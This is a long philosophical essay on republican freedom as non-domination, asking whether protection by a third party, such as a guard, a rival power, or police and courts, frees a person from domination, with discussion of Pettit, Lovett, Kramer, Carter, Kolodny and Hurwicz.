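# Whether protection by third-party checks can count as freedom from domination

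## What freedom from domination means, and where third-party checks enter

In current political philosophy, republicanism is a theory of freedom with no particular connection to the parties of that name. It holds that people are unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Its advocates call exposure to such power domination, and they define freedom as its absence. They draw on writers from Cicero through Machiavelli and the English republicans of the seventeenth century to the American founders. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have done most to develop these ideas into a modern theory.

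The theory is harder to apply when a third party prevents the interference. Let A be a person, B an agent strong enough to interfere with her, and C a third party who stops B from doing so. A has no say over C. She did not appoint C, cannot give C orders, and could not replace C if C lost interest. Is A free, or only safe for the time being? The same structure appears when a great power shields small cities from its rival, when an employer treats workers decently because a competitor would otherwise hire them, and when people rely on rival AI systems to hold one another back. Republicans disagree about the answer, and much of their disagreement comes from the word "uncontrolled" in their definition of freedom.

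### The kind master

Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of a *dominus*, or master. The standard example in the modern literature is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The law lets the master whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he leaves them alone.

The rival view is freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin influentially defended in the twentieth century. It holds that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices, so these slaves have a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes further consequences that many people find even harder to accept. A kind master's slaves are freer than a cruel master's, and a slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so provokes him less, becomes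 freer as he gets better at pleasing him. Republicans agree that he is better off but deny that he is any freer, because he still needs his master's permission for whatever he does. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

The encyclopedia's companion example is a colony whose imperial rulers are too indifferent to govern it. The colonists revolt, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is only the absence of interference, independence has made the colonists less free, which seems the wrong result.

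Berlin pictured free choice as a set of doors that must all be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by coming to like prison. Pettit accepts this in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if the doorkeeper leaves every door open, he has what Pettit calls standby control, because a person can go through only if he lets her. Pettit concludes that freedom requires that every door be open and that there be no doorkeeper.

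A third-party check adds another person, C, who stands next to the doorkeeper, B, ready to stop him from blocking A. This may end B's power over whether A goes through the door, or it may make A depend on C's permission instead of B's.

### Interference, uncontrolled power and external checks

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define A as free in a choice insofar as "no B has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in A's choice". A and B may be individuals or organised groups.

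B interferes with A when he removes one of her options, replaces it, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of those things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* uses A's bicycle as an example. If B runs over it, he removes her option of riding it. If he slashes the tyre, he replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. If he tells a credulous A that only idiots ride bicycles like hers, and she leaves it at home out of embarrassment, he has misrepresented the option. A penalty counts as a replacement, because doing something and being penalised for it is a different option from simply doing it. On Pettit's view, a reward that A may refuse does not count, because it adds an option and leaves her existing ones unchanged.

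Domination is subjection to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that agent uses it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire staff for speaking out about politics but lets them say what they please at election time. He writes that they have latitude, not liberty. For B to dominate A, B must be able to use this power more or less at will, with little difficulty or danger to himself, so the power comes in degrees. A third party, C, may therefore be able to prevent domination by making it dangerous for B to harm A, even if C doesn't make it physically impossible.

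B's own conscience, on the other hand, does not count as an external check. An external check is something other than an agent's goodwill that stops the agent from interfering, while internal restraint is the agent's own decision, however firm, not to interfere. Lovett and Pettit grant that virtuous self-restraint does not remove domination. They have to, because a kind master restrains himself and still dominates. Pettit has allowed one exception, that an internal obstacle can count if it truly disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might, so that he could not interfere even if he chose to.

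This strictness has drawn objections, above all from feminist philosophers who write about care. A devoted nurse has the physical capacity to infect a wound, and a loving father could throw his child down the stairs, but it seems harsh to say that they dominate the people they look after. The Stanford entry on domination reports one reply, which reads "capacity" socially or legally, so that B has the relevant power if he could interfere without risk of sanction. Laws against neglect and abuse leave the father as strong as before, but they expose him to punishment if he uses his strength to harm the child. On this reading a check works through consequences, and Pettit adds that these need not be legal. The prospect of ostracism or lost esteem may visibly keep the rich from using some of their powers over the poor. Such a check is still external, because it depends on how other people would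 respond and not on how B feels about what he might do.

### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

In *Republicanism* (1997), the book that shaped the modern theory, Pettit described dominating power as "arbitrary". By *On the People's Terms* (2012) he preferred "uncontrolled". Readers had misunderstood the older word in two ways. Some took it to mean random, but a slave who can predict his master's every move is no freer for it. Others took it to mean unjust, and objected that nobody could then say who was free without first settling what justice requires. Pettit's 2026 paper distinguishes an arbitrary *power of interference*, meaning an unchecked power to interfere, from a power of *arbitrary interference*, which sounds like a power to do something unjustified. He means the first, and uses it as a descriptive term. According to *Lovett*, Effert's review of *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022),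 Lovett also drops "arbitrary" in that book, partly because it is ambiguous, and writes of suitable control instead.

The Stanford entry on republicanism treats this change as a clarification that left Pettit's view the same, while *What is arbitrary power? (2017)* counts it as a change of position. On the earlier position, as that paper reconstructs it, power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it. On the later one, power is arbitrary when those people do not control it. The paper favours the earlier position.

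If C forces B to respect A's interests, then B's power over A is not arbitrary in the first sense, whoever C is and whatever A thinks of C. In the second sense, C's efforts make no difference unless A has some control over C. So a reader who takes the 1997 book as the canonical statement and one who takes the 2012 book as canonical may reach opposite verdicts on the same protected person, each with good textual grounds for calling the verdict republican.

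### How much protection is enough

Republicans agree that the protection must be robust. Lovett and Pettit take this to mean that it must hold even if A's wants change and, more importantly, even if what B wants A to do changes. So a prisoner does not become free by learning to love his cell, and A is not free if the protection depends on B's good mood.

Probability still matters to republicans, though people often read them as saying it doesn't. Suppose one B has a 1 in 100 chance of turning hostile, and nothing would stop him if he did. Another B has a 1 in 2 chance of turning hostile, but the courts would stop him 49 times in 50. The overall chance of interference is 1 in 100 in both cases, but A's safety depends on B's temper in the first and on the courts in the second. Lovett and Pettit want the chance of non-interference to be as high as possible *given* that B is hostile, however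 likely that hostility is. By that measure the second A is much better protected, even though her B is more likely to turn hostile.

No obstacle to interference is perfect, so there has to be a standard for how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, under which A has adequate protection when she can look B in the eye without reason for fear or deference based on B's power to interfere with her. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a timid person passes even if she trembles before someone who can do nothing to her, and a defiant slave fails even if he can hold his master's gaze. Fear also does not count if it has a source other than B's power to interfere, such as B's deciding vote on A's pay rise. Lovett and Pettit add that the test measures protection only once it is settled that B has power to interfere. They compare it to checking whether a child's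 spots have gone, which shows recovery from measles only if the child had measles.

Some choices also matter more than others. Someone who could take the last seat in a café before A gets there has some power over her options, but it would be silly to call her unfree for that reason. For republicans, a free person is one who securely enjoys the basic liberties on equal terms with others. These are choices such as speech, association, residence, employment and ownership. Law and custom have to define them so that everyone can exercise them at once, so they could not include driving on whichever side of the road one likes. Their exact content varies with the society and its technology.

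Both standards assume that the threat to A comes from B. Lovett and Pettit name variations in A's and B's preferences, and the eyeball test requires that A be able to look B in the eye. A third-party check introduces another agent, C, who may reliably stop B, whatever B wants, but only for as long as C wants to. A can then look B in the eye and still have good reason to be careful what she says to C.

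### Private masters and the state

Republicans use two Roman terms for the sources of domination. *Dominium* is domination by private parties, such as a master, a husband, an employer or a corporation. *Imperium* is domination by the state. Pettit now often calls these horizontal and vertical domination.

The usual remedy for private domination is a state. Criminal law protects people directly, and other laws let them protect themselves by filing for divorce, suing, or joining a union. In the terms used above, the state is C, the third party that protects each citizen (A) from every stronger neighbour (B). But anything strong enough to restrain every B is also strong enough to dominate A, and republicans have long worried about who will restrain the state. Their usual answer is to give citizens shared control over it through elections, courts and the right to protest, so that nobody has reason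 to fear officials or defer to them because of their powers.

Where that answer is available, third-party protection poses no special problem for republicans, because A has a share in controlling her protector. (Some critics argue that it fails even there, because a people able to control the state could also gang up on any one citizen, so republican freedom is impossible.) The problem arises when A has no share in that control, as with a slave under an official guardian or a city between two empires.

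### Who has to hold the check

Lovett and Pettit's definition requires that B's power be controlled but leaves open who must control it, and they acknowledge that republicans differ on this. Some hold that A herself must control it, directly or indirectly. Others accept control by people who make common cause with A, or by well-designed legal and constitutional constraints. Whether third-party checks can count as freedom from domination depends on which view is right, but Lovett and Pettit mention the disagreement in only one sentence of a paper about something else.

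The view that A must hold the check can be called the control account. On this account, B's power stops dominating A only if A controls that power, alone or jointly with others. The Stanford entry on republicanism gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her, but he does not dominate her, because he acts on her instructions. Pettit and many other republicans hold a view of this kind about the state.

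The control account is only one republican position. Lovett, also a republican, defends a procedural account of arbitrariness in *What counts as arbitrary power?* that, by his own description, departs from the main one. On his account, effective and commonly known rules are enough to stop B's power from dominating, whoever enforces them. Pettit presents his own version as the one he finds most useful and says that other neo-republicans do not share it in every detail. So an argument of the form "A does not control C, therefore A is unfree, as republicans have always said" still needs a reason for preferring the control account.

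A's complaint about B was that she had to live by his permission, and if she cannot direct her protection, she still seems to live by someone's permission. This favours the control account. On the other hand, if B cannot interfere with A whatever he wants, she does appear to have escaped domination by B. Any remaining complaint is about C, and it may be different or smaller. The intermediate position, which accepts control by those who make common cause with A, is the least developed of the three and the hardest to apply. An ally who shares A's aims clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that a rival of B's does when it blocks B purely for its own advantage and A benefits by accident.

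### What to ask of a third-party check

Whichever account is right, a good deal depends on how the particular check works. Four questions bring out the differences.

1. **Who can set it off?** A union member can call a strike and a wronged tenant can sue. In both cases A has a means of contestation, a channel for challenging a decision that can actually change or stop it. Where only C decides when to act, A has to hope that C is watching and cares.
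2. **Does it survive a change of will?** The change may be B's, A's or C's. A check that fails once A does something C dislikes is a weak protection for her choices, even if B never gets past it.
3. **Can the checkers combine?** If B and C could come to terms, A's safety rests on their continuing not to. Lovett and Pettit distinguish agents who might one day learn to act together from agents who already could if they wished, and hold that only the latter dominate.
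4. **What restrains the checker?** C has enough power to stop B. Something may limit what C can do with that power, or nothing may.

On the second question, Pettit's recent work suggests that A may not be dominated now. He distinguishes an agent who can interfere now from the possibility that some agent might gain that power later, and holds that only the former dominates anyone. If C's check really holds, a hostile B would fail today, and the chance that C will one day leave is a chance of future domination, which A should worry about in proportion to its likelihood. It is doubtful that this settles the matter, because B already has the strength and the opportunity to interfere, and only a decision that C could reverse prevents it. We would still have to decide whether C's continuing goodwill counts as part of B's present situation or as luck, which is close to the original question.

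An objection from the philosopher Niko Kolodny complicates the fourth question. He has argued that whoever can check a power can also expose someone to it by lifting the check. Pettit answers that a whole people cannot do this at will, because it has a shared plan for restraining the government but none for ceasing to. Similarly, drivers who together follow the rules of the road do not thereby gain the ability to abandon them together. That seems right about a people, but a single patron, such as C, can stop protecting A at any time without coordinating with anyone. If C lets A know that protection will end unless she obeys, her option of defying C now carries a penalty, and by Pettit's own definition C is interfering with her. C might reply that the protection was always a favour, and that ending it takes away nothing that was hers.

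## The gentle giant, and whether a low risk of interference is enough for freedom

The philosopher Matthew Kramer uses a thought experiment to distinguish being in someone's power from being unfree. A giant is so strong that his neighbours could not resist him, but he lives apart from them and harms no one. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that the giant takes away any of their freedom, because there is practically no chance that he will interfere with them.

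The gentle giant is a harder case for republicans than the kind master. The master legally owns his slaves and they have to live around him every day, so much is wrong with their situation besides what he could do to them. The giant's neighbours have no such dealings with him. If they are unfree, it can only be because of what he could do to them, and Kramer thinks that matters only to the extent that he is likely to do it.

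### How probability enters the liberal measure

Kramer and Ian Carter, who both pressed this argument against republicans in 2008, hold a "pure negative" conception of freedom, on which people make someone unfree to do something only by making it impossible. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) gives the example of a neighbour's garden wall. He is unfree to enter the garden if the wall is three metres high and he cannot scale it, but free to enter if it is two metres high and he could get over with a huge effort. He would also be free to enter if the neighbour opened a door in the wall and credibly threatened to kill him for using it.

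Carter defends this surprising result by arguing that threats work in the same way as offers. A $10,000 reward for not parking in a certain space will normally do more to keep a driver out than a $10 fine for parking there. So anyone who says that the fine removes the freedom to park should say the same of the reward. Pettit, who counts penalties as interference but not rewards that people can refuse, would reject the comparison.

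Carter can say that threats reduce freedom because he counts combinations of actions. Someone who can do only one of x, y and z has three possible courses of action, while someone who can also combine them has seven and is freer. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim able to keep her money or walk away, but not both, so he reduces her overall freedom without removing any single action. Carter measures that freedom by considering how likely it is that someone would make each combination impossible if she tried it. He thinks it would be absurd to call two people equally free when one has a 99% chance of being stopped and the other a 1% chance. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, Carter and Kramer's criticism rests mainly on the claim that how free people are now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with them later.

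Freedom can shrink in this way without anyone issuing a threat. If B would imprison A for speaking her mind, A cannot both speak and stay at liberty, even if B has never told her so and she has no wish to speak. Carter also allows that unused power can reduce freedom, as long as there is some probability that its holder will use it. Strictly, then, Kramer's verdict holds only if the chance that the giant will turn on his neighbours is zero, or too small to matter. This view answers the problem of the flattering slave better than a plain doctrine of non-interference can, because it implies that if her master would lock her up for insolence, she doesn't become free by never being insolent.

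Carter and the republicans therefore agree that we have to ask what would happen if A did something else, but they disagree about how to treat B's dispositions. Carter considers B's actual dispositions and the chance that they will change, whereas republicans ask what would happen if B wanted something else, however unlikely that is.

### Two giants with the same risk

Suppose one village lies near a benevolent giant who has a 1% chance of turning hostile in the coming year, and nothing would stop him if he did. Another village lies near a giant who is already hostile and certain to attack, but a guard has a 99% chance of holding him off for the whole year. The risk to a villager is the chance that the giant is hostile multiplied by the chance that a hostile giant succeeds, which is 1% in both villages.

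| Village | Chance that the giant is hostile | Chance that he succeeds if hostile | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent giant, no guard | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Hostile giant, guard | 100% | 1% | 1% |

On Carter's measure, the villagers in the two places are equally free. If each of the seven combinations of x, y and z has a 1% chance of being prevented, the total of what he calls expected preclusion is 0.07 in both.

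Republicans care most about the chance that the giant succeeds if he is hostile, which is 100% for the unguarded giant and 1% for the guarded one. If the chance of the unguarded giant turning hostile rose to 50%, his villagers' risk would also rise to 50%. The guarded giant already wants to attack, so no change in what he wants can push the risk above 1%.

This is also why the guard helps even if A does not command him. His arrival cuts a hostile giant's chance of success from 100% to 1%, whether A hired him, a king sent him, or he has a private grudge against giants. Defenders of the control account would still say that A lacks freedom, since she controls neither the giant nor the guard, but they can agree that the giant now has much less power over her.

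How good the protection is depends on why the guard is only 99% reliable. He might always try to stop the giant and fail one time in 100. Or he might always succeed if he tried, but have a 1% chance of not bothering. In the second case, A would have no protection if the giant were hostile and the guard indifferent, so her safety depends on the guard's mood much as it once depended on the giant's. A republican who insists on asking what would happen if the giant's wishes changed has no obvious reason to hold the guard's wishes fixed.

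The risk of interference also grows over time. If the guard stops 99% of *attacks*, and the giant attacks 100 times a year, the chance that at least one attack gets through in a year is about 63%, assuming the attacks are independent. A would then have good reason to be afraid, and would fail the eyeball test.

### Whether the two theories differ in practice

Carter makes a broader claim, which Moen (2020) calls the "equivalent-judgments thesis" and examines in *The Republican Dilemma*. He grants that freedom as non-domination and pure negative freedom are different concepts, but thinks the difference is irrelevant to judging how free someone is or deciding how to promote freedom in a society.

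The thesis is more plausible for real societies than for invented ones like the two villages, which look like a counterexample because republicans and liberals rank them differently. We seldom know that a powerful person has only a 1% chance of turning nasty, and people's characters change. So someone who only wanted to lower the risk of interference would usually restrain the powerful, as republicans recommend. Even in the benevolent giant's village, an equally good guard would cut the risk from 1% to 0.01%.

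Moen concludes that the thesis holds for Pettit's version of republicanism, because the protection Pettit asks for also promotes pure negative freedom. He sees only one way for republicans to avoid this conclusion, which is to count fewer things as interference and demand more robust protection against what they still count. This would require citizens strongly committed to defending one another's freedom. Moen thinks producing such citizens would mean shaping people's preferences more than a society with many ways of life could accept.

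Even if both theories favour guards, they may disagree about how much a guard is worth. For the benevolent giant's neighbours, a guard would lower the overall risk by less than one percentage point, which may not justify his wages. A republican would reply that the guard removes nearly all of the giant's power over them. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) offers a middle position in which domination affects the quality of freedom but not its quantity. Unguarded villagers could then have as much freedom as guarded ones, but it would be worth less.

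### Remote threats

If the giant's power makes others unfree however unlikely he is to use it, republicans need to explain how far this principle extends. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. In the story, Gaus had never heard of the general. He admits that he was less secure than he thought, but finds it counterintuitive that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson argued along similar lines in 2007. Such critics worry that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, far too many things will count as making them unfree. They think a theory of freedom should instead consider actual and probable interference.

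Pettit replied in 2008 with a position he called bounded probabilism, which *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* describes. It uses his distinction between having power now and perhaps gaining it later, and strictly demands that an agent who already has uncontrolled power have no possibility of using it. A full-grown giant therefore counts against freedom whatever his temper, while a child who might grow into a giant counts only in proportion to the probability that he will.

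Taken literally, this standard is too strict. A guard who fails one time in 100 leaves an attack possible, so the guarded village would count as no better off than the unguarded one. Lovett and Pettit's later standard avoids the problem by treating protection against a hostile agent as a matter of degree.

Bounded probabilism doesn't stop the general from counting as a dominator either, because he already has the missiles. Lovett and Christopher McCammon would exclude him because, in their view, domination can exist only in a social relationship, where people take one another into account when deciding what to do. Nobody takes account of a general they have never heard of. By this test, even Kramer's giant might dominate nobody if his neighbours go about their business as though he weren't there.

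*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects the restriction. People can depend on someone without knowing it, as when he secretly manipulates their options, and anyone who found out about the general would have reason to start acting with him in mind. The paper therefore accepts that the general dominates people, and treats the case as evidence of a gap in their protection, since no institution was monitoring the missiles. Pettit similarly says in his 2026 paper that a person who learns only afterwards that she was in someone's power will recognise that she was not fully free at the time.

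This seems the better answer, because otherwise B could end his domination of A by keeping her ignorant. But it commits republicans to counting people as unfree in some odd cases. The paper on distant threats excludes accidents, interference that has no bearing on a person's status as a citizen, and dangers that would arise only if human psychology or society changed drastically, but none of these exclusions covers the case of the general.

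### Kolodny's alternative: inferiority to another person

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the basic complaint is about inferiority, and that everyone has a claim against ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. One person may rank above another by having power over her, by having more power than she does over other people, or by enjoying more regard than she does without having earned it.

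As Pettit reads the book, inferiority also depends on what the people involved do and feel. B's power makes A his inferior if he exercises it, if he welcomes or exploits it, or if she submits to it, for example by fearing him or by feeling grateful that he holds back. Only an individual human being can be her superior. Kolodny thinks ranking a person below an organisation is a kind of category mistake.

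Even a real inequality of this sort may be unobjectionable, or less objectionable, if something tempers it. Kolodny's tempering factors are that:

- the inequality is a passing episode
- it applies only in some contexts, or restricts the weaker person only in limited ways
- the weaker person can readily escape it
- egalitarian rules govern it
- the two people also have a deeper relationship as equals.

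Each of these contrasts with bondage and caste, which Kolodny treats as the extreme cases. For state officials, whose power is vast and nearly inescapable, he adds further conditions. Impersonal reasons must justify their power and guide its use, and officials must be subject to their own decisions. Citizens must have equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and officials must answer to citizens but not the other way round.

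Kolodny's view gives little reason to object to the gentle giant, who doesn't use his strength and keeps to himself, so his neighbours can ignore him. Kolodny complains that republicans worry about a "counterfactual world" in which B treats A badly, when they should worry about what happens in this one. He also argues that domination, as republicans define it, would be everywhere, which Pettit denies. On Kolodny's view, the guard may be more of a problem than the giant. If the guard expects gratitude and A gives it, she now has a protector who wants deference, which the giant did not.

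Pettit answers that power is a fact about the actual world. A giant who could crush A has that capacity today, which gives her a reason for concern beyond the probability that he will use it.

Pettit also objects that Kolodny's view leaves too much to goodwill. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If her problem were inferiority, Pettit argues, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed towards her, and perhaps to regret his power. Nora would have only herself to blame if she failed to stop submitting. But to end domination, the law has to change, and a good law would protect her whether or not either of them noticed it, as antibodies protect people who don't know they have them. Pettit raises a similar doubt about the conditions on officials, which protect citizens only if a constitution forces officials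 to meet them. If officials merely ought to meet them, citizens depend on their goodwill.

The objection about goodwill is strong, but Pettit overstates how easily one person's attitude could end the inequality. On his own reading of Kolodny, any one of the three conditions is enough for inequality, so both Nora and Torvald would have to change. A defiant Nora would still be inferior to a Torvald who openly relished his position, and a reluctant Torvald would still be superior to a Nora who felt grateful to him. Kolodny can also condemn most kind masters, since their slaves usually fear them or feel grateful to them. He disagrees with republicans most sharply in cases like the giant's, where there is enormous power and hardly any relationship.

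### What it means to call the neighbours lucky

The giant's neighbours seem lucky. For Kramer and Carter, that luck describes how the neighbours came to be free. The neighbours might have had a worse giant, but they are still free, just as an heir who might have had poorer parents is still rich.

Republicans would say that the neighbours are lucky rather than free, because they can do as they like only as long as the giant is willing to let them. With a guard in place, the giant's mood hardly matters. But the neighbours may still be lucky that the guard came, and if he is free to leave, they need that luck to continue.

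Kolodny thinks the neighbours are lucky that the giant does not want to act as their superior. They can bring about part of this good fortune themselves by refusing to treat him as one.

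## A citizen protected by police and courts

Suppose A's neighbour, B, wants part of her garden and is strong enough to take it. He leaves it alone because A would call the police and a court would make him give the land back. A did not choose the officers or the judge, and if she told them to arrest someone she merely disliked, they would ignore her. She has no more authority over them than the giant's neighbours had over a guard who came on a king's orders.

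Republicans nevertheless think A can be free, provided she and her fellow citizens share control of the state, so they use her case as the standard for judging other third-party checks. But it's not obvious that anyone's share of control is large enough to matter.

### Protection from B

Pettit wants laws that protect everyone, and special laws for people in vulnerable positions, such as spouses, workers and consumers. Both kinds include laws that let people protect themselves, so A can sue B over the garden without waiting for an official to act.

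The right to sue is worth little to someone who cannot afford a lawyer, so Pettit also wants the state to guarantee access to legal advice, a basic education, and enough support to keep people from hunger and homelessness. If A relied on B for food, she would have reason to defer to him however good the courts were. Pettit admits that the law cannot usefully address some kinds of domination, such as domination through gossip, bullying or mockery.

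### Protection from the state

The state interferes with citizens all the time, by making laws, enforcing them and punishing offenders. Pettit doesn't think it dominates people merely by existing, since no agent decided that everyone must live under some state. But he describes three powers through which a state could dominate them: corralling power to stop them from leaving, discriminatory power to single some of them out for worse treatment, and discretionary power to make whatever laws it likes.

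A constitutional right to leave removes the government's power to corral its citizens. Pettit wants the rule of law to guard against discriminatory power. It requires laws to be general, stable and understandable, and all agencies to interpret them in the same way. He thinks this probably depends on having judges independent of the rest of the government. But a government could still pass a terrible law, publish it, apply it to everyone and let anyone who objected emigrate.

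To prevent that, citizens need some control over what the law says. Pettit describes three forms of it:

- Selectional control is control over who governs, through elections and through open, accountable procedures for appointing other officials.
- Contestatory control is the ability to challenge the government in the courts, the media and the streets.
- Disciplinary control consists of limits that make the government less able to resist the people, such as checks and balances, entrenched rights and a duty to justify decisions by reasons that all sides consider relevant.

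Pettit opposes electing judges, because judges who needed votes would have an incentive to please their supporters. So on his view, the official who decides A's case against B should be someone neither of them can vote out.

Even in a well-run democracy, A will sometimes lose. The government may decide to build a prison next to her house. Pettit proposes a tough-luck test, which the system passes if she has good reason to think that the decision was just bad luck and did not depend on officials being hostile or indifferent to her. The system still passes if some officials dislike her and enjoyed voting for the prison, as long as its proper operation would have produced the same decision without their hostility.

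### What control requires

The control account needs an explanation of what it takes for A and her fellow citizens to control the state. Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* sets out Pettit's definition of control from *On the People's Terms*. It requires people to have influence over the process that leads to a result and to use that influence to direct the process, so that their influence makes the kind of difference they are trying to make.

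People often influence an outcome without directing it. Shoppers who buy more bread, for example, may raise its price, though none of them wants it to rise. Lovett and Pettit contrast ordinary shoppers with boycotters, who coordinate their purchases to put pressure on a producer. They think citizens in a democracy are more like the boycotters. However bitterly citizens disagree about policy, they accept a shared aim of playing by democratic rules, much as chess opponents accept the rules of the game.

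Laws can also match what people want even when those people have no influence over them. A police force might answer to no one and still be honest, stop every burglar and never trouble the innocent. A would then be as safe as in the best-run democracy, and perhaps safer. On the control account, she is still unfree, because the officers could search her house tomorrow or stop answering her calls, and only their good character prevents them. They act as she would have told them to, but not because she has any say. Consulting her every year would not help unless something forced them to take notice of her answers. The force is another benevolent master, and A might have had a better chance of fighting the neighbour it replaced.

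Not everyone finds this convincing. Pettit cites the eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley, who thought an absolute government could be "no less free than the purest democracy", and Berlin, who saw no necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule. Defenders of the procedural account would first ask whether effective rules bind the officers, regardless of who enforces the rules.

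Dzoba accepts Pettit's definition of control but doubts that the institutions Pettit proposes satisfy it. Elected legislators have much more influence over the law than the people who elect them, and nothing in Pettit's model guarantees that voters' influence will move legislation in the direction they want. Dzoba would give ordinary citizens institutional means to check officials and affect legislation more directly. Pettit could accept this change, since he has said he is less committed to his model of democracy than to the theory behind it. But the more control the theory requires, the fewer existing states will meet its standard, and the less safely we can treat an ordinary citizen as a clear example of a free person.

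### The size of A's share

Assaf Sharon and Niko Kolodny object that a tiny equal share of control is not control by the individual. If A votes against a tax and has to pay it anyway, other people have decided the matter for her. Kolodny argues that if the complaint is about being subject to any alien power, A could escape it only by turning the state's commands into commands she gives herself, which he doesn't think anyone can do.

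The share is small. Suppose A votes in a referendum along with a million other people, each of whom is equally likely to vote either way. Her vote decides the result only if the others tie, and the chance of that is about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. Even this estimate is high, because if each of the others has a 52% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie is practically zero.

Like the first calculation, Kolodny's own test of equal influence assumes that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He admits that the assumption is unrealistic, and that a permanent minority could have equal influence by this test and still lose every vote.

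Pettit replies that no citizen could command the state, since citizens disagree about what it should do, but that they can constrain it together in a way that protects each of them. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he argues that a state can be legitimate without each citizen's consent or citizens' collective command over it, but only if they share equally in disciplining what it does in their name. A's share of control is small only because everyone else has one too, and Pettit assumes that nobody can resent having to live on equal terms with others and share control with them.

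This answers a complaint about unfairness, but less clearly a complaint about lack of control. In an honest lottery, for example, everyone who buys one ticket has an equal chance of winning, but none of them controls the draw.

Contestation gives Pettit a better answer, because A's right to sue does not shrink as the population grows. A court can stop the police from searching her house even if a million voters want them to. For protection against officials, this right matters more than a vote. But a judge's order stops the police only if they obey it, so A's individual power depends on how many other people behave.

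*Domination and Democratic Legislation* accepts more of the objection, arguing that even democratic legislative authority always creates a new site of domination. Republicans can still defend democratic procedures as the best way to minimise domination while keeping everyone equally free. If that is right, the police and courts reduce A's domination without ending it. Republicans could not then dismiss other third-party checks merely because some domination remains, and would have to specify how much domination is too much.

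### The disposition to resist

Elections and courts restrain a government that respects them, but a government might cancel the election and ignore the court. Lovett and Pettit therefore add a second level of popular control, which is the people's ability to resist a government that violates the constitution. People have this ability when they all know, and know that the others know, that anyone who protests an abuse can expect many others to back them, actively or passively.

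Lovett and Pettit describe two kinds of democracy in which this may fail. In one, the authorities intimidate people, so anyone who supports a protester risks retaliation. In the other, people are too indifferent to politics to join in. They think it helps to divide power among many hands and to have civic groups that watch the government. Memories of successful protests also help, because they show people what to do next time. Ideally, the government expects resistance and so rarely provokes it. (Thomas Simpson argues that a people with this much power would itself dominate every citizen.)

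Pettit concedes that law cannot protect people unless they are brave, defiant enough to assert their rights, and cooperative enough to share in controlling the state. This is awkward for a theory that does not count goodwill as protection. If a citizen is free only because her fellow citizens are brave and public-spirited, she seems to depend on their character as a slave depends on his master's. Republicans need other citizens to have reasons to defend her that don't depend on kindness.

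### Who guards the guards

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. If the guards need guarding, so do the people who guard them, and the number of people is limited. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argues that enforcement can succeed without an infinite supply of guardians.

Some enforcement needs no guardian, as when a device in a car park slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Hurwicz also believes that some people, whom he calls intervenors, would not behave corruptly themselves and have enough power or prestige to discourage corruption in others. He thinks some judges are like this, though such people may be rare. Republicans can welcome intervenors, but they cannot base A's freedom on them, because an honest judge may be an external check on the police, but only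 his own conscience restrains the judge.

Hurwicz's other solutions do not require anyone to be honest. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors hold elected office. Voters can vote them out, so the supervisors have an incentive to make the police do their job. The guarding forms a circle, because the police in turn guard the voters.

In another example from Hurwicz, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. If being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, the treasure is safe.

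That is a large assumption, since the three guards could agree to share the treasure. Hurwicz himself describes an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to theirs. Higher officials, who were not elected, set up a sting operation and prosecuted the people involved. Hurwicz thinks these officials acted out of self-interest, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

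The voters and the treasure are both safe if all goes well, but only the voters do some of the guarding. If the guards' incentives changed, the voters could at least try to restore them. So we need to know whether A is more like a voter or more like the treasure.

### Law as an equilibrium

In game theory, a pattern of conduct is a Nash equilibrium if no party would gain by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. A well-functioning legal system looks like one. The police obey judges because officers who disobeyed would lose their jobs, and the officials who would dismiss them have similar reasons to do so.

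Hurwicz rejects the claim, sometimes made, that equilibria enforce themselves because nobody has an incentive to depart from them. He objects that this claim usually considers only legal moves. An official who would gain nothing from any lawful change in his behaviour may still gain a great deal from taking a bribe. Hurwicz calls the game that includes illegal moves the true game, and thinks that enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones in that game.

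Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, uses the term "self-enforcing", but in a sense that Hurwicz could accept. Stable democracy requires that officials find it in their own interests to respect the limits on their power. So the equilibrium has to hold in the true game, where breaking the constitution is an option.

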